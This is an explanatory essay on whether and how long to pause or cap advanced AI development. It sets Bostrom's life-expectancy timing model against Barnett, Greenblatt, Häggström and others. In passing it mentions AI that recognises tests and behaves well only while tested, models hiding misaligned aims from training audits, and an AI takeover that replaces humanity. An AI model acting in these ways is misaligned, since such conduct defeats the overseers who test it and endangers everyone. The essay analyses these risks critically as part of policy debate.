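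Even these weak tests help. If the system is available today and later safety progress is slow, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later safety progress is somewhat faster, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, because people can launch once the results look good. These estimates assume that decision-makers act on the results, as Bostrom notes, and that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well during it.

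The background death rate can also change during a pause. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to rise than fall as AI nears this level, since AI could spread bioweapons or help start a war. A rising death rate would favour a shorter pause, while a falling one would favour a longer pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to less danger than waiting ten years does now.

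If a cap left human-level AI working on medicine, and those systems made real progress against ageing, the main reason to lift the cap quickly would weaken. A reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's paper never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence, even though this could change the optimal delay by decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the optimal delay, but said such progress had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

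### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ship can cross open water quickly but should slow down near the dock, where a mistake is most likely to do damage and the crew can see the obstacles. He thinks developers should likewise move quickly until they could build the system, then be ready to slow down before scaling it up and deploying it widely.

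Bostrom isn't against every cap. Plan A is roughly similar to what he proposes, and the disagreement is mostly about the length of the pause, since he usually concludes that it should last months or a few years. The treaty from Scher and colleagues would stop development earlier, at a stage where he expects safety work to be less productive. He never defines AGI or superintelligence precisely, though, so it isn't clear whether a cap at human level would fall before or after the point where he would slow down.

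The paper says its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". This is partly because real governments can't just choose a launch date. A pause might come too early, leading people to conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes exempted on national security grounds. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability. A pause might also become a permanent ban.

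Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he says that no developer is clearly ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A longer pause would need government involvement, which he expects to bring more problems.

Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and offers his analysis as one component of a more complicated view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

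### Who needs an early launch most

The best launch date for the average person is wrong for many individuals. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, someone with five years left to live would do best with a launch today, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in constant pain also have reason to accept more risk than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and might gain far more from a successful launch.

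Bostrom bases another argument for speed on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If the old, sick and poor are worse off and would gain from an earlier launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. Having younger populations doesn't give poor countries a reason to prefer waiting, because he finds that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

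Giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours speed if the old count as worse off because they have few years left, but it favours waiting if the young do because they have lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the medicine.

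He finds total lifespan a more plausible measure. In rich countries it also favours speed, because people of about 80 can expect the shortest total lives of anyone now alive. Centenarians have already lived longer than that, and children will benefit from decades of medical progress.

On another view, someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. This would favour a much later launch, since an early one would endanger the young, who have most to lose, for little benefit to the old. Bostrom answers that people undervalue old age because it now comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even under present conditions, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

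That is a good reply to the idea of a full life, but the argument for speed has another weakness, which is that it weights people by how they would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead weight them by how they actually end up, and the worst-off people in any of these outcomes might be small children whom a failed launch kills. An 80-year-old who dies during a delay has had far more life than they have, so giving priority to whoever ends up with the least life could favour waiting. It also matters whether the poor would receive the treatments, since otherwise an early launch would expose them to the danger without the benefit.

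### The assumptions that carry the result

Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Putting other figures into his basic formula, again with a starting risk of 50%, shows how much it matters:

| Remaining life after success | Now-or-never threshold | Wait at 1% progress | Wait at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 74 years | 19.5 years |
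| 100 years | 60% | 15.5 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | Launch now | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | Almost 100% | Launch now | 9.1 years |

If superintelligence would add more than about 200 years of life, the exact number hardly affects the best time to launch, so it mostly doesn't matter whether 1,400 years is too high or too low. The timing depends on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all. If it would add only 20 years, the best wait at 10% progress doubles, and the case for launching at once under slow progress disappears.

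Bostrom's model sets the yearly death rate at 2.5% because a constant risk of that size gives people an average of 40 more years of life. That rate deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, the figure used in the baseline calculation. At 2.5%, 22% of people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, about three times as many as at the current rate.

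With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait at 10% progress rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The true figure lies between the two, since the death rate among people now alive will climb as they age. At 1% progress, a year's wait would still save half a percent of humanity from catastrophe, but at this death rate it would lose less than 0.4% to ordinary deaths, so waiting would be better than launching at once. Launching early looks better in the model partly because the model overstates how soon most people will die.

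The average life expectancy also doesn't show who receives the extra years. Suppose only one person in ten gets the new treatments and the rest live 40 more years. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would risk death for no extra life. Bostrom mentions that people in the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets such questions aside. The problem is smaller if treatments start out expensive and soon become cheap, as many drugs do.

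The optimum is also quite flat, so small changes in what people value can move it a long way. A reader on LessWrong considered a case with a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, in which the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is about 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction would have fallen from about 19% to 6%. The model leaves out whether people would consent to the gamble and what they want besides more years of good life. No one knows in advance how productive safety work will be, a problem that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses.

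The basic model also assumes a single launch that either kills everyone or succeeds. A failure could be worse than death, and if it were as bad as success is good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. A failure could also be milder, since a misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive. Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of misalignment would then be higher.

Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances rather than a single launch, but expects the same trade-offs to apply. Some of those trade-offs would be quite different, however. If weaker systems had already delivered much of the medical benefit, fewer people would die while the last and most dangerous step was delayed. Developers might also learn from failures that people survived. But each new system could bring its own risk, and ten in a row with a 2% chance of catastrophe each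 would carry a combined risk of about 18%. With several competing developers, one company's delay would remove little of the danger if a less careful rival launched first.

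## The case against delay from what can be predicted

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his 2026 models to see what would follow for people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that decisions about AI should mostly leave out future generations too, because nobody can predict how today's choices will affect the distant future. He thinks we can predict that faster AI progress would bring better medicine, more wealth and new products to billions of people alive today, so he wants to speed it up.

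"Accelerationism" often means something more extreme than Barnett's view. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), a critical article in *Science*, uses the word for the idea that developers should speed up AI without restraint to bring about radical social change. Barnett would accept some restraint. He would delay AI by a year to cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point.

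### Checking the two trades

The table applies the harshest assumption from the baseline calculation, that superhuman AI would prevent every death and capped AI would prevent none.

| Trade | Lives lost to the delay | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| One year for ten points | 62 million | 820 million |
| Ten years for one point | 620 million | 82 million |

Barnett is right about both trades if only living people count. The first removes 10 percentage points of risk per year of delay and the second removes 0.1, both far from the break-even of 0.75. Most real disagreements about a cap fall between those two rates, where these examples don't help much.

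Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing during a decade's delay is too high. At 62 million deaths a year the total is 620 million, and it would be about 680 million if yearly deaths rose to 74 million by 2035. Even with the lower figure, the second trade fails unless superhuman AI would prevent fewer than about 13 in every 100 deaths beyond those that capped AI would prevent.

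The case for delay does succeed if future people are counted, even if there will be only ten times as many of them as there are people now. Each percentage point of risk is then equivalent to about 900 million lives. Barnett therefore needs a reason not to count future people, and he gives two.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Barnett's first reason is that long-range forecasts are worthless. Economists have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about its effects over 20 or 30 years. Nobody would support a catastrophic war because a calculation showed it would do enormous good over the next billion years. He thinks people reject such calculations because they know they are bad at predicting, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

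The long-run effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict. If everyone dies in 2035, there will be no humans in 2135 or in a million years. A housing policy has no comparably predictable long-run effect. In a reply to the essay, Charlie Guthmann gives an example of a rough but useful forecast. Someone who visited the chimpanzees five million years ago and learned that humans were coming couldn't have predicted much about human history, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

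Guthmann also objects that Barnett can't claim ignorance of AI's harms while taking its benefits for granted. The objection is strongest for medicine because no technology has ever ended ageing, so a forecast that AI will soon do so is not an ordinary short-term prediction. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggests that the amount of change, rather than the number of years, limits how far ahead we can forecast. If the economy grew ten times as fast, we might be able to forecast only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. That would make the medical benefits harder to predict as well as the distant future, because they would arrive during that rapid change.

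### Whether AI successors would be a replacement

Barnett accepts that deflecting a giant asteroid could matter for billions of years, so his case can't rest on unpredictability alone. His second reason is specific to AI. An asteroid might leave no intelligent life behind, but AI that killed everyone would presumably keep running, build its own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. This "catastrophe of replacement", as Barnett calls it, would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the argument from "Astronomical Waste" wouldn't apply because the universe would not be left empty.

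This is reassuring only if the AI civilisation would be worth having. One worry is that the AI might not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy what it built. Barnett thinks this worry rests on an unjustified belief that biology is special. In an earlier discussion he described himself as an illusionist about consciousness and a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks what matters is whether beings get what they want. He would value AI that makes long-term plans even if its goals looked bizarre or meaningless to humans. Many people hold neither view and have much less reason to find the replacement reassuring.

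The AI could also be conscious and have terrible values. David Denkenberger points out that human extinction is a merely local disaster only if the AI's future would be worth almost exactly as much as the human one. Bostrom estimates 10²³ future biological lives, so a difference of one part in ten trillion is worth ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. The two futures are very unlikely to be that close in value.

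The difference could favour the AI. Barnett has said that we know too little to assume that an AI civilisation would be worse, and has compared replacement by AI to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. Critics answer that children share our genes and culture, which makes them much more likely to care about what we care about. AI trained on human writing would share some of the culture. But in this scenario the AI has just killed eight billion people who wanted to live, which is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't put much weight on what others want.

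Barnett's better reply to Denkenberger is that stopping an AI takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control, prevention extends human control only for a period that is very short by cosmic standards. Denkenberger agrees that humans will probably lose control in the end, but says that even a 1% chance of keeping it leaves astronomical stakes. The arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies a small probability by a huge number, and Barnett distrusts arguments of that kind. A delay could also matter even if humans eventually lost control. If people used the time to learn how to give AI good values, the AI that took over might be a much better successor.

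Some extinctions would leave no successor. Toby Tremlett gives the example of people using AI to make bioweapons before AI can keep itself running. If those weapons killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the AI would stop too.

### Power to destroy and power to cure

Nearly every account of how AI might kill everyone assumes that it would be extraordinarily capable. Barnett argues that AI this capable could do just as much good. He cites a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Technology like that could cure ageing as easily as it could destroy humanity, Barnett says. (David Manheim objects that Yudkowsky offers these machines as one concrete example, and that his argument doesn't depend on them.)

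Barnett is probably right that the possible benefits are as large as the possible harms. Many people who want to slow AI down agree with him, including some whose elderly relatives might not live to see the benefits. But this doesn't make the benefits and harms equally likely. Another reader replied that curing ageing is a specific goal, while almost any goal an AI pursued on a large enough scale could destroy humanity as a side effect. Powerful AI would have to be aligned before anyone could count on it to cure ageing.

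AI may also need less capability to cause mass harm than to cure ageing. An AI that was very good at designing viruses could help someone kill an enormous number of people long before any AI understood how to stop ageing.

### Learning from use

Barnett thinks the chance of AI causing extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He bases the second claim on the history of other technologies. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions, not because engineers stopped work to think about safety in the abstract. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. In January 2026 he wrote that language models had become steadily better at doing what users want and that he saw no evidence that their good behaviour was a deception.

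This is a good argument against a pause in which researchers only write theory. It is weaker when applied to the most dangerous systems, because somebody has to survive an accident to learn from it. After an aeroplane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and other airlines can change their procedures. Nobody could do this if an AI killed everyone, so people would have to learn from weaker systems beforehand and hope that the lessons still applied to one that could take over. The lessons might apply quite well, but a hundred years of improvements in lift safety gives us little evidence about whether they would.

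Anthropic describes a way to learn from failures before they do any damage, rather than from a disaster that people survive. Its researchers would audit a model repeatedly during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again, until the model seemed well aligned or repeated failures forced them to change the plan. This works only if the audits can detect a model that is hiding its aims, and it takes time that a company racing its rivals may not have.

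The history of technology doesn't clearly favour acceleration, either. The blogger titotal agrees with Barnett that society adapts to a technology as it spreads, but points out that adapting is harder when the technology changes very quickly. A cap at human level would let people keep using the systems below it and learning from their mistakes. Under Plan A, they would have a decade to do so. They wouldn't gain experience with stronger systems, but that experience is valuable only if it is safe to get.

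### Freedom and the burden of proof

Some supporters of delay say people should be more careful when the stakes are enormous. Barnett knows of no historical case that clearly vindicates this rule, and doubts that the world would be better off if Britain had industrialised much more cautiously. Caution across a whole society also requires governments to coerce people. He would rather start from a presumption of liberty and ask those who want restrictions to justify them.

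Some accelerationists go further and object to calling the loss a forgone benefit. In their view, a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die that year, but a government that forbids the research is more like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint during an operation. Their critics reply that patients have no right to work that nobody has done yet, and that the disease is what kills them.

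Even if the surgeon comparison is right, it doesn't settle much. A company that builds dangerous AI imposes a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. Under a presumption of liberty, that should count against the company, and how much it counts depends on the size of the risk.

### What a well-timed pause could achieve

Barnett debated that question with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in May 2025. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) had argued that the two sides of the AI debate share the most important interests, since everyone gains from a great future and from staying alive. Barnett replied in the comments that his disagreements often come down to values, such as how bad it would be if delayed medical progress let our ageing parents die. But once he and Greenblatt gave numbers, most of their disagreement turned out to be about facts.

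| Question | Barnett | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction within 30 years | About 4% | About 6% |
| Effect of a well-timed pause on the risk | Tiny | Cuts it by a half or a third |
| Effect of a pause on concentration of power | Probably increases it | Probably reduces it |
| Extinction risk that common sense would accept to avoid a year's delay | Nearer 1 point | Nearer 0.1 points |

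Greenblatt's preferred pause would begin when AI could do all the work of safety research. It would stop increases in general ability but let people keep using existing systems and developing new applications. He fears that without a pause, AI could go from matching human AI researchers to being vastly superhuman in less than a year, and possibly in under four months. Developers might then have only a few months to do safety work with the most relevant systems, and devote perhaps 7% of their effort to it. Two extra years at 70% would allow roughly a hundred times as much safety work, since both the time and the share of effort would be about ten times greater.

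Nobody knows whether a hundred times as much work would halve the risk. But Greenblatt's case doesn't rely on future generations. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and, for people alive today, treats a takeover as about as bad as three-fifths of them dying. Halving that chance is therefore worth:

15% × 3/5 = 9% of everyone alive

Two years of ordinary deaths come to about 1.5% of the population. He has also defended a pause of up to five years, which he thinks could easily halve the risk. Five years of ordinary deaths come to about 3.75%, so this pause would also be worthwhile.

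Barnett doubts that researchers would get much done during a pause, since he thinks they learn mainly by building systems and seeing how people use them. He also fears that enforcing a pause would require an authoritarian institution. Greenblatt answers that a very fast transition would also destroy this way of learning, because each system would be out of date before anyone had much experience with it. He adds that such a transition could leave a tiny group with enormous power before the rest of the world had time to react.

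Greenblatt suggests pausing only if that is needed to keep at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI that is vastly superhuman. If that progress would take longer anyway, as Barnett may expect, the rule would cause no delay.

Barnett thinks society cares mostly about people now alive, and points out that it spends much more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt thinks most people care more about children living full lives than about old people living much longer. This difference in values makes a tenfold difference in the last row of the table, but it hardly affects the result. A two-year pause that reduced takeover risk by 15 percentage points would easily pass at either rate, and one that reduced it by 0.05 points would fail at both.

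Barnett's own estimate of the risk, a 4% chance of extinction, leads to the same conclusion. Halving it would remove two percentage points, slightly more than the 1.5 needed to justify a two-year delay under the harshest assumptions. If he came to believe that a short pause would halve the risk, he would have a reason to support it without changing his mind about future people. But the margin is small, and he could still oppose the pause because of the lost freedom or because he expects AI to make life much richer as well as longer. A five-year pause would need a reduction of 3.75 points, so halving the risk would not justify it unless AI could prevent only a fraction of deaths.

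Some supporters of restraint agree with Barnett that time alone does little. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, warns, as Bostrom does, that a badly timed pause can backfire. It gives a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 95% depends on people carrying out the plan well. A co-author of the plan puts the chance of the international deal breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years at about 50%.

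*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also supports restraint, but concedes that the drawbacks of the available ways of slowing AI can outweigh their benefits, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains.

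## The case for waiting even if only living people count

Barnett leaves distant generations out of decisions about AI because nobody can predict how today's choices will affect them. Some people who want to slow AI down are content to leave them out too. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy for arguments about the far future but now considers them "an impractical detour". He sees little reason to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

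### If catastrophe is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title almost literally. Bostrom describes them as regarding superintelligence as almost certain doom. If they are right, a cap forgoes hardly any benefit, because superhuman AI would hardly ever live up to its promise. Let p be the chance of catastrophe and B the benefit if all goes well:

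expected benefit = (1 − p) × B

The table uses Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of remaining life for B. The last column applies the same discount to the 62 million deaths a year in the baseline calculation.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected years of life after a launch | Lives that a year's delay loses on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 56 million |
| 50% | 700 | 31 million |
| 90% | 140 | 6.2 million |
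| 99% | 14 | 620,000 |

At a 99% risk, launching superintelligence would leave people with 14 more years of life on average, instead of the 40 they can expect without it. Some people would still die because of a delay, but lowering the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would make up for a year of delay.

This argument works only if the risk is close to 100%. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. Their overall estimate is then about 55%, so they should still expect 45% of the benefit. A 55% risk is an excellent reason to wait if waiting lowers it, but the benefits forgone by waiting still count.

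The length of the delay also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses. Most people now alive would probably die before that happened. They would lose almost nothing by missing it if the risk is 99%, but would lose most of what AI could have done for them if the risk is 10%.

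### Who may take the gamble

At lower probabilities there is a real benefit to gain, but Häggström objects to a few companies gambling everyone's lives for it. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives.

Any sane passenger would refuse the jump, but it would save only five minutes, while superhuman AI might save the passenger's life. Häggström accepts that AI could do vastly more good than the jump, so we can't use the example to decide how much risk to take. It better illustrates what is wrong with taking the risk without asking the people exposed to it. The driver asks his passengers, who know the odds, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody, and there are no reliable odds to give.

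In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this shouldn't be called informed consent.

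Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks people should have a say even if the launch would succeed, since it would upend their jobs and much of society. Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper, and Häggström says this suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

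Jan Kulveit made a related complaint on LessWrong, saying that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably still decide, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice no matter who should make it. He added that the process that settles the question probably won't be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so what matters in practice is how people might nudge it.

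That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's main point that no calculation entitles a company to launch without asking.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that exposing others to a risk of death can't be wrong in itself, because we all do it. A driver may run somebody over, and a friendly conversation may pass on the flu. Once we accept this, he says, we are back to arguing about numbers.

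Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which he thinks is less than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. But driving is a poor example of risk without consent, because voters can change speed limits and licensing rules, and most of the people at risk also benefit from roads. Häggström wants roughly this kind of collective consent for AI.

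The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

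### The dying have not agreed to wait

Häggström's rule requires a majority for building superintelligence but not for holding it back. A cap also has losers who never agreed to it, such as a patient with two years to live whom superhuman AI might have cured. If every person could veto either choice, both would be forbidden, even though one of them has to happen. People have to choose between them collectively, and they should count that patient's interest as well as everybody else's.

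There is still a good reason to treat the choices differently, because patients normally have a right to risk their own lives but not other people's. A hospital can offer a dying woman an untested drug because she bears nearly all the risk. Launching superhuman AI to save her would put everyone else at risk too. Voters can also reverse a cap later, unlike an extinction, although that would be too late for anyone who has died in the meantime.

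Cryonics means preserving a body or brain after death in the hope that future technology can revive the person. The dying can take this gamble without endangering anyone else. A LessWrong reader pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for cryonics if we replace the chance of doom with the chance that cryonics fails.

Bostrom thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing cryonics methods preserve people well enough, and agrees that progress in cryonics would make it best to wait longer for superintelligence. But he notes that hardly anyone signs up and that the social obstacles look formidable, so cryonics does little for the dying at present. The lack of interest might also mean that people are less eager to gamble for a very long life than Bostrom's calculations assume, though many may just think that cryonics won't work.

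Old and young people have sharply different interests in a delay. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 70% chance of dying within ten years and a ten-year-old has a 1% chance. Suppose each cares only about living to see a successful launch, and a ten-year cap would remove all the risk from launching. The cap is then better for the 85-year-old only if launching today would carry more than a 70% risk, while it is better for the child if the risk is above 1%. The break-even of 7.5 points for a ten-year delay is an average over people as different as these.

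| Person | What they lose if the launch waits | What they lose in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Old or seriously ill | Probably their only chance of a cure | The few years they had left |
| Poor adult | Years of a much better life, and some chance of a cure | Several decades, perhaps hard ones |
| Healthy child | A few years of better life | Nearly a whole lifetime |

If we count only ordinary years of life, children lose the most in a catastrophe. They can't vote, so even a worldwide referendum would leave out the people with the strongest interest in waiting. Their parents might vote with them in mind, but that depends on adults caring about more than their own lifespans.

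Waiting isn't safe for children either, since it leaves them exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But Bostrom concedes that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively, concern for living people would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

Bostrom measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which are years of life weighted by how good they are to live. Kulveit objected that this total leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

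In reply, Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that people also love their parents, who may not have long to live. In the paper he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He thinks that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already don't understand how most technology works. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had "(lamely)" set aside.

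The argument that concern for relatives cancels out is plausible if people care as much about their older relatives as their younger ones. It is weaker if parents would give up more to let a child grow up than adult children would to give a parent extra decades. It also doesn't apply to the wish for humanity to continue. That wish isn't directed at any particular person, so concern for grandparents can't cancel it.

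The wish for humanity to continue can count under the person-affecting view, because living people have it. If they value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining lives, each of them loses twice as much from extinction, and the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.38. If they value it a tenth as much, the break-even falls only to about 0.68.

In Bostrom's timing model, the effect on the best launch date can be much larger. The LessWrong reader who calculated the wait if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations also calculated it for half. Launches then came at least 28 years later in every case in Bostrom's main table where waiting makes AI safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait would be about 38 years, and the remaining risk would be under half a percent.

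No one would give up exactly half of their life, though. At the model's death rate, about 60% of people now alive would die during those 38 years, and the rest would probably live for centuries. Old people would bear most of the sacrifice, whether or not they wanted to make it.

Readers disagreed about how much people care about humanity's future. Oliver Habryka was confident that nearly all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the current population, and leave large debts to their successors. Another reader cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

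These observations suggest that people give the future much less weight than the present, but they don't show that people give it none, which is what Bostrom's QALY models assume. Birth rates are especially weak evidence, since someone who doesn't want children may still want other people to have them. Habryka thinks policy is short-sighted because the future is hard to predict, and he points out that this excuse doesn't apply to extinction.

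Some people may not want a very long life at all. One reader noted that most societies give it no priority, and another that many religious and conservative people find the idea repellent. Häggström expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't name even 1% and would think the question absurd.

A defender of the calculation could reply that these people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to the kind that pursues very long lives for people despite a 95% chance that everyone dies.

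### Whether the 97% threshold would justify killing most people

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. He adds in a footnote that this probability could instead stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A LessWrong reader argued that the footnote undermines the paper.

The reader asks us to compare two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% get the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both:

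3% × 1,400 = 42 years

This is slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so either deal is better than doing nothing under the model. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but the first looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild. The reader concludes that we should reject the first deal too.

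Bostrom replied that his later models include some of what the simplest one omits. The reader answered that launching at a high risk can still be optimal in these models. With only safety progress added, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch when the risk is still 32%. In the model, this is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

Bostrom gave two further reasons to treat the deals differently. Killing people at random may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good on some measure. The second deal also leads to extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

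Inequality is a good reason to find the second deal worse, because it doesn't apply to the first. The point about killing is weaker, because a company that launches a system while expecting a 32% chance that everyone dies is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

The reader's argument is convincing at high levels of risk but doesn't rule out every gamble. Societies accept vaccines that kill a very small number of people and save many more, which has the same structure as the second deal. The comparison is most useful as a test of a proposed risk. Anyone who would accept a 5% chance of extinction for longer lives, but not the certain deaths of 410 million people chosen at random, needs a reason why the gamble is better, and Bostrom's point about inequality may or may not be enough.

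### What surveys have asked

Consent and preferences both depend on what people want. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of Americans' hopes and fears about AI, which YouGov ran online in November and December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, the survey covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over, from every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

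Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was among the top three hopes of 48% of respondents, ahead of helping people with disabilities at 36%. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%.

The results suggest that many people would regard slower medical progress as a real loss, but they don't show how much risk anyone would accept to avoid it. A person can rank a cure for cancer first and still refuse a 1% chance of extinction to get it sooner.

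Polls about extinction show the opposite gap. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. About 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both results but warns that they are hard to compare because the dates and populations differ.

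The statement doesn't mention delay or lost cures. Barnett could agree with it and still oppose a pause, since even he would delay AI by a year to remove ten percentage points of risk. Häggström thinks polls show a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. Even if he is right, support for slowing down doesn't show how many years people would wait, and a Western majority isn't the worldwide one he asks for.

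A more useful poll would describe both the benefit and the harm of waiting. Pollsters could ask people to suppose that waiting ten years would cut the chance of everyone dying from 10% to 5%, but 300 million people would die of diseases AI could have cured. They could then vary the numbers to find where people change their minds. This might settle the tenfold disagreement between Barnett and Greenblatt about how much risk people with common-sense views would accept to avoid a year's delay. But answers to such strange questions would probably depend a lot on the wording, and the preferences of a healthy majority could still outweigh those of people who are dying.

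People's answers also depend on what they expect AI to do. Someone who doubts that AI will discover much has little reason to accept any risk for it. If most voters rejected the gamble, a poll that didn't specify the benefit wouldn't show whether they were unwilling to risk extinction for a cure or just didn't believe AI would find one.

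## The case for narrow tools instead of general superhuman AI

Some supporters of a cap doubt that cures depend on general superhuman AI. They think AI built for particular jobs, or AI that answers questions but never acts on its own, could bring most of the same medical and scientific benefits at far less risk. A poll that asked people to weigh cures against a risk of extinction would be based on the assumption these supporters doubt.

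If advocates of narrow tools are right, a cap forgoes much less than in the baseline calculation. If narrow tools could prevent half of the deaths that superhuman AI would prevent during a ten-year cap, the break-even would fall from 7.5 percentage points to 3.75. If they could prevent nine-tenths, it would fall to 0.75. But if they could prevent only a tenth, it would still be 6.75, and the tools would hardly affect the case for a cap.

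### What each design gives up

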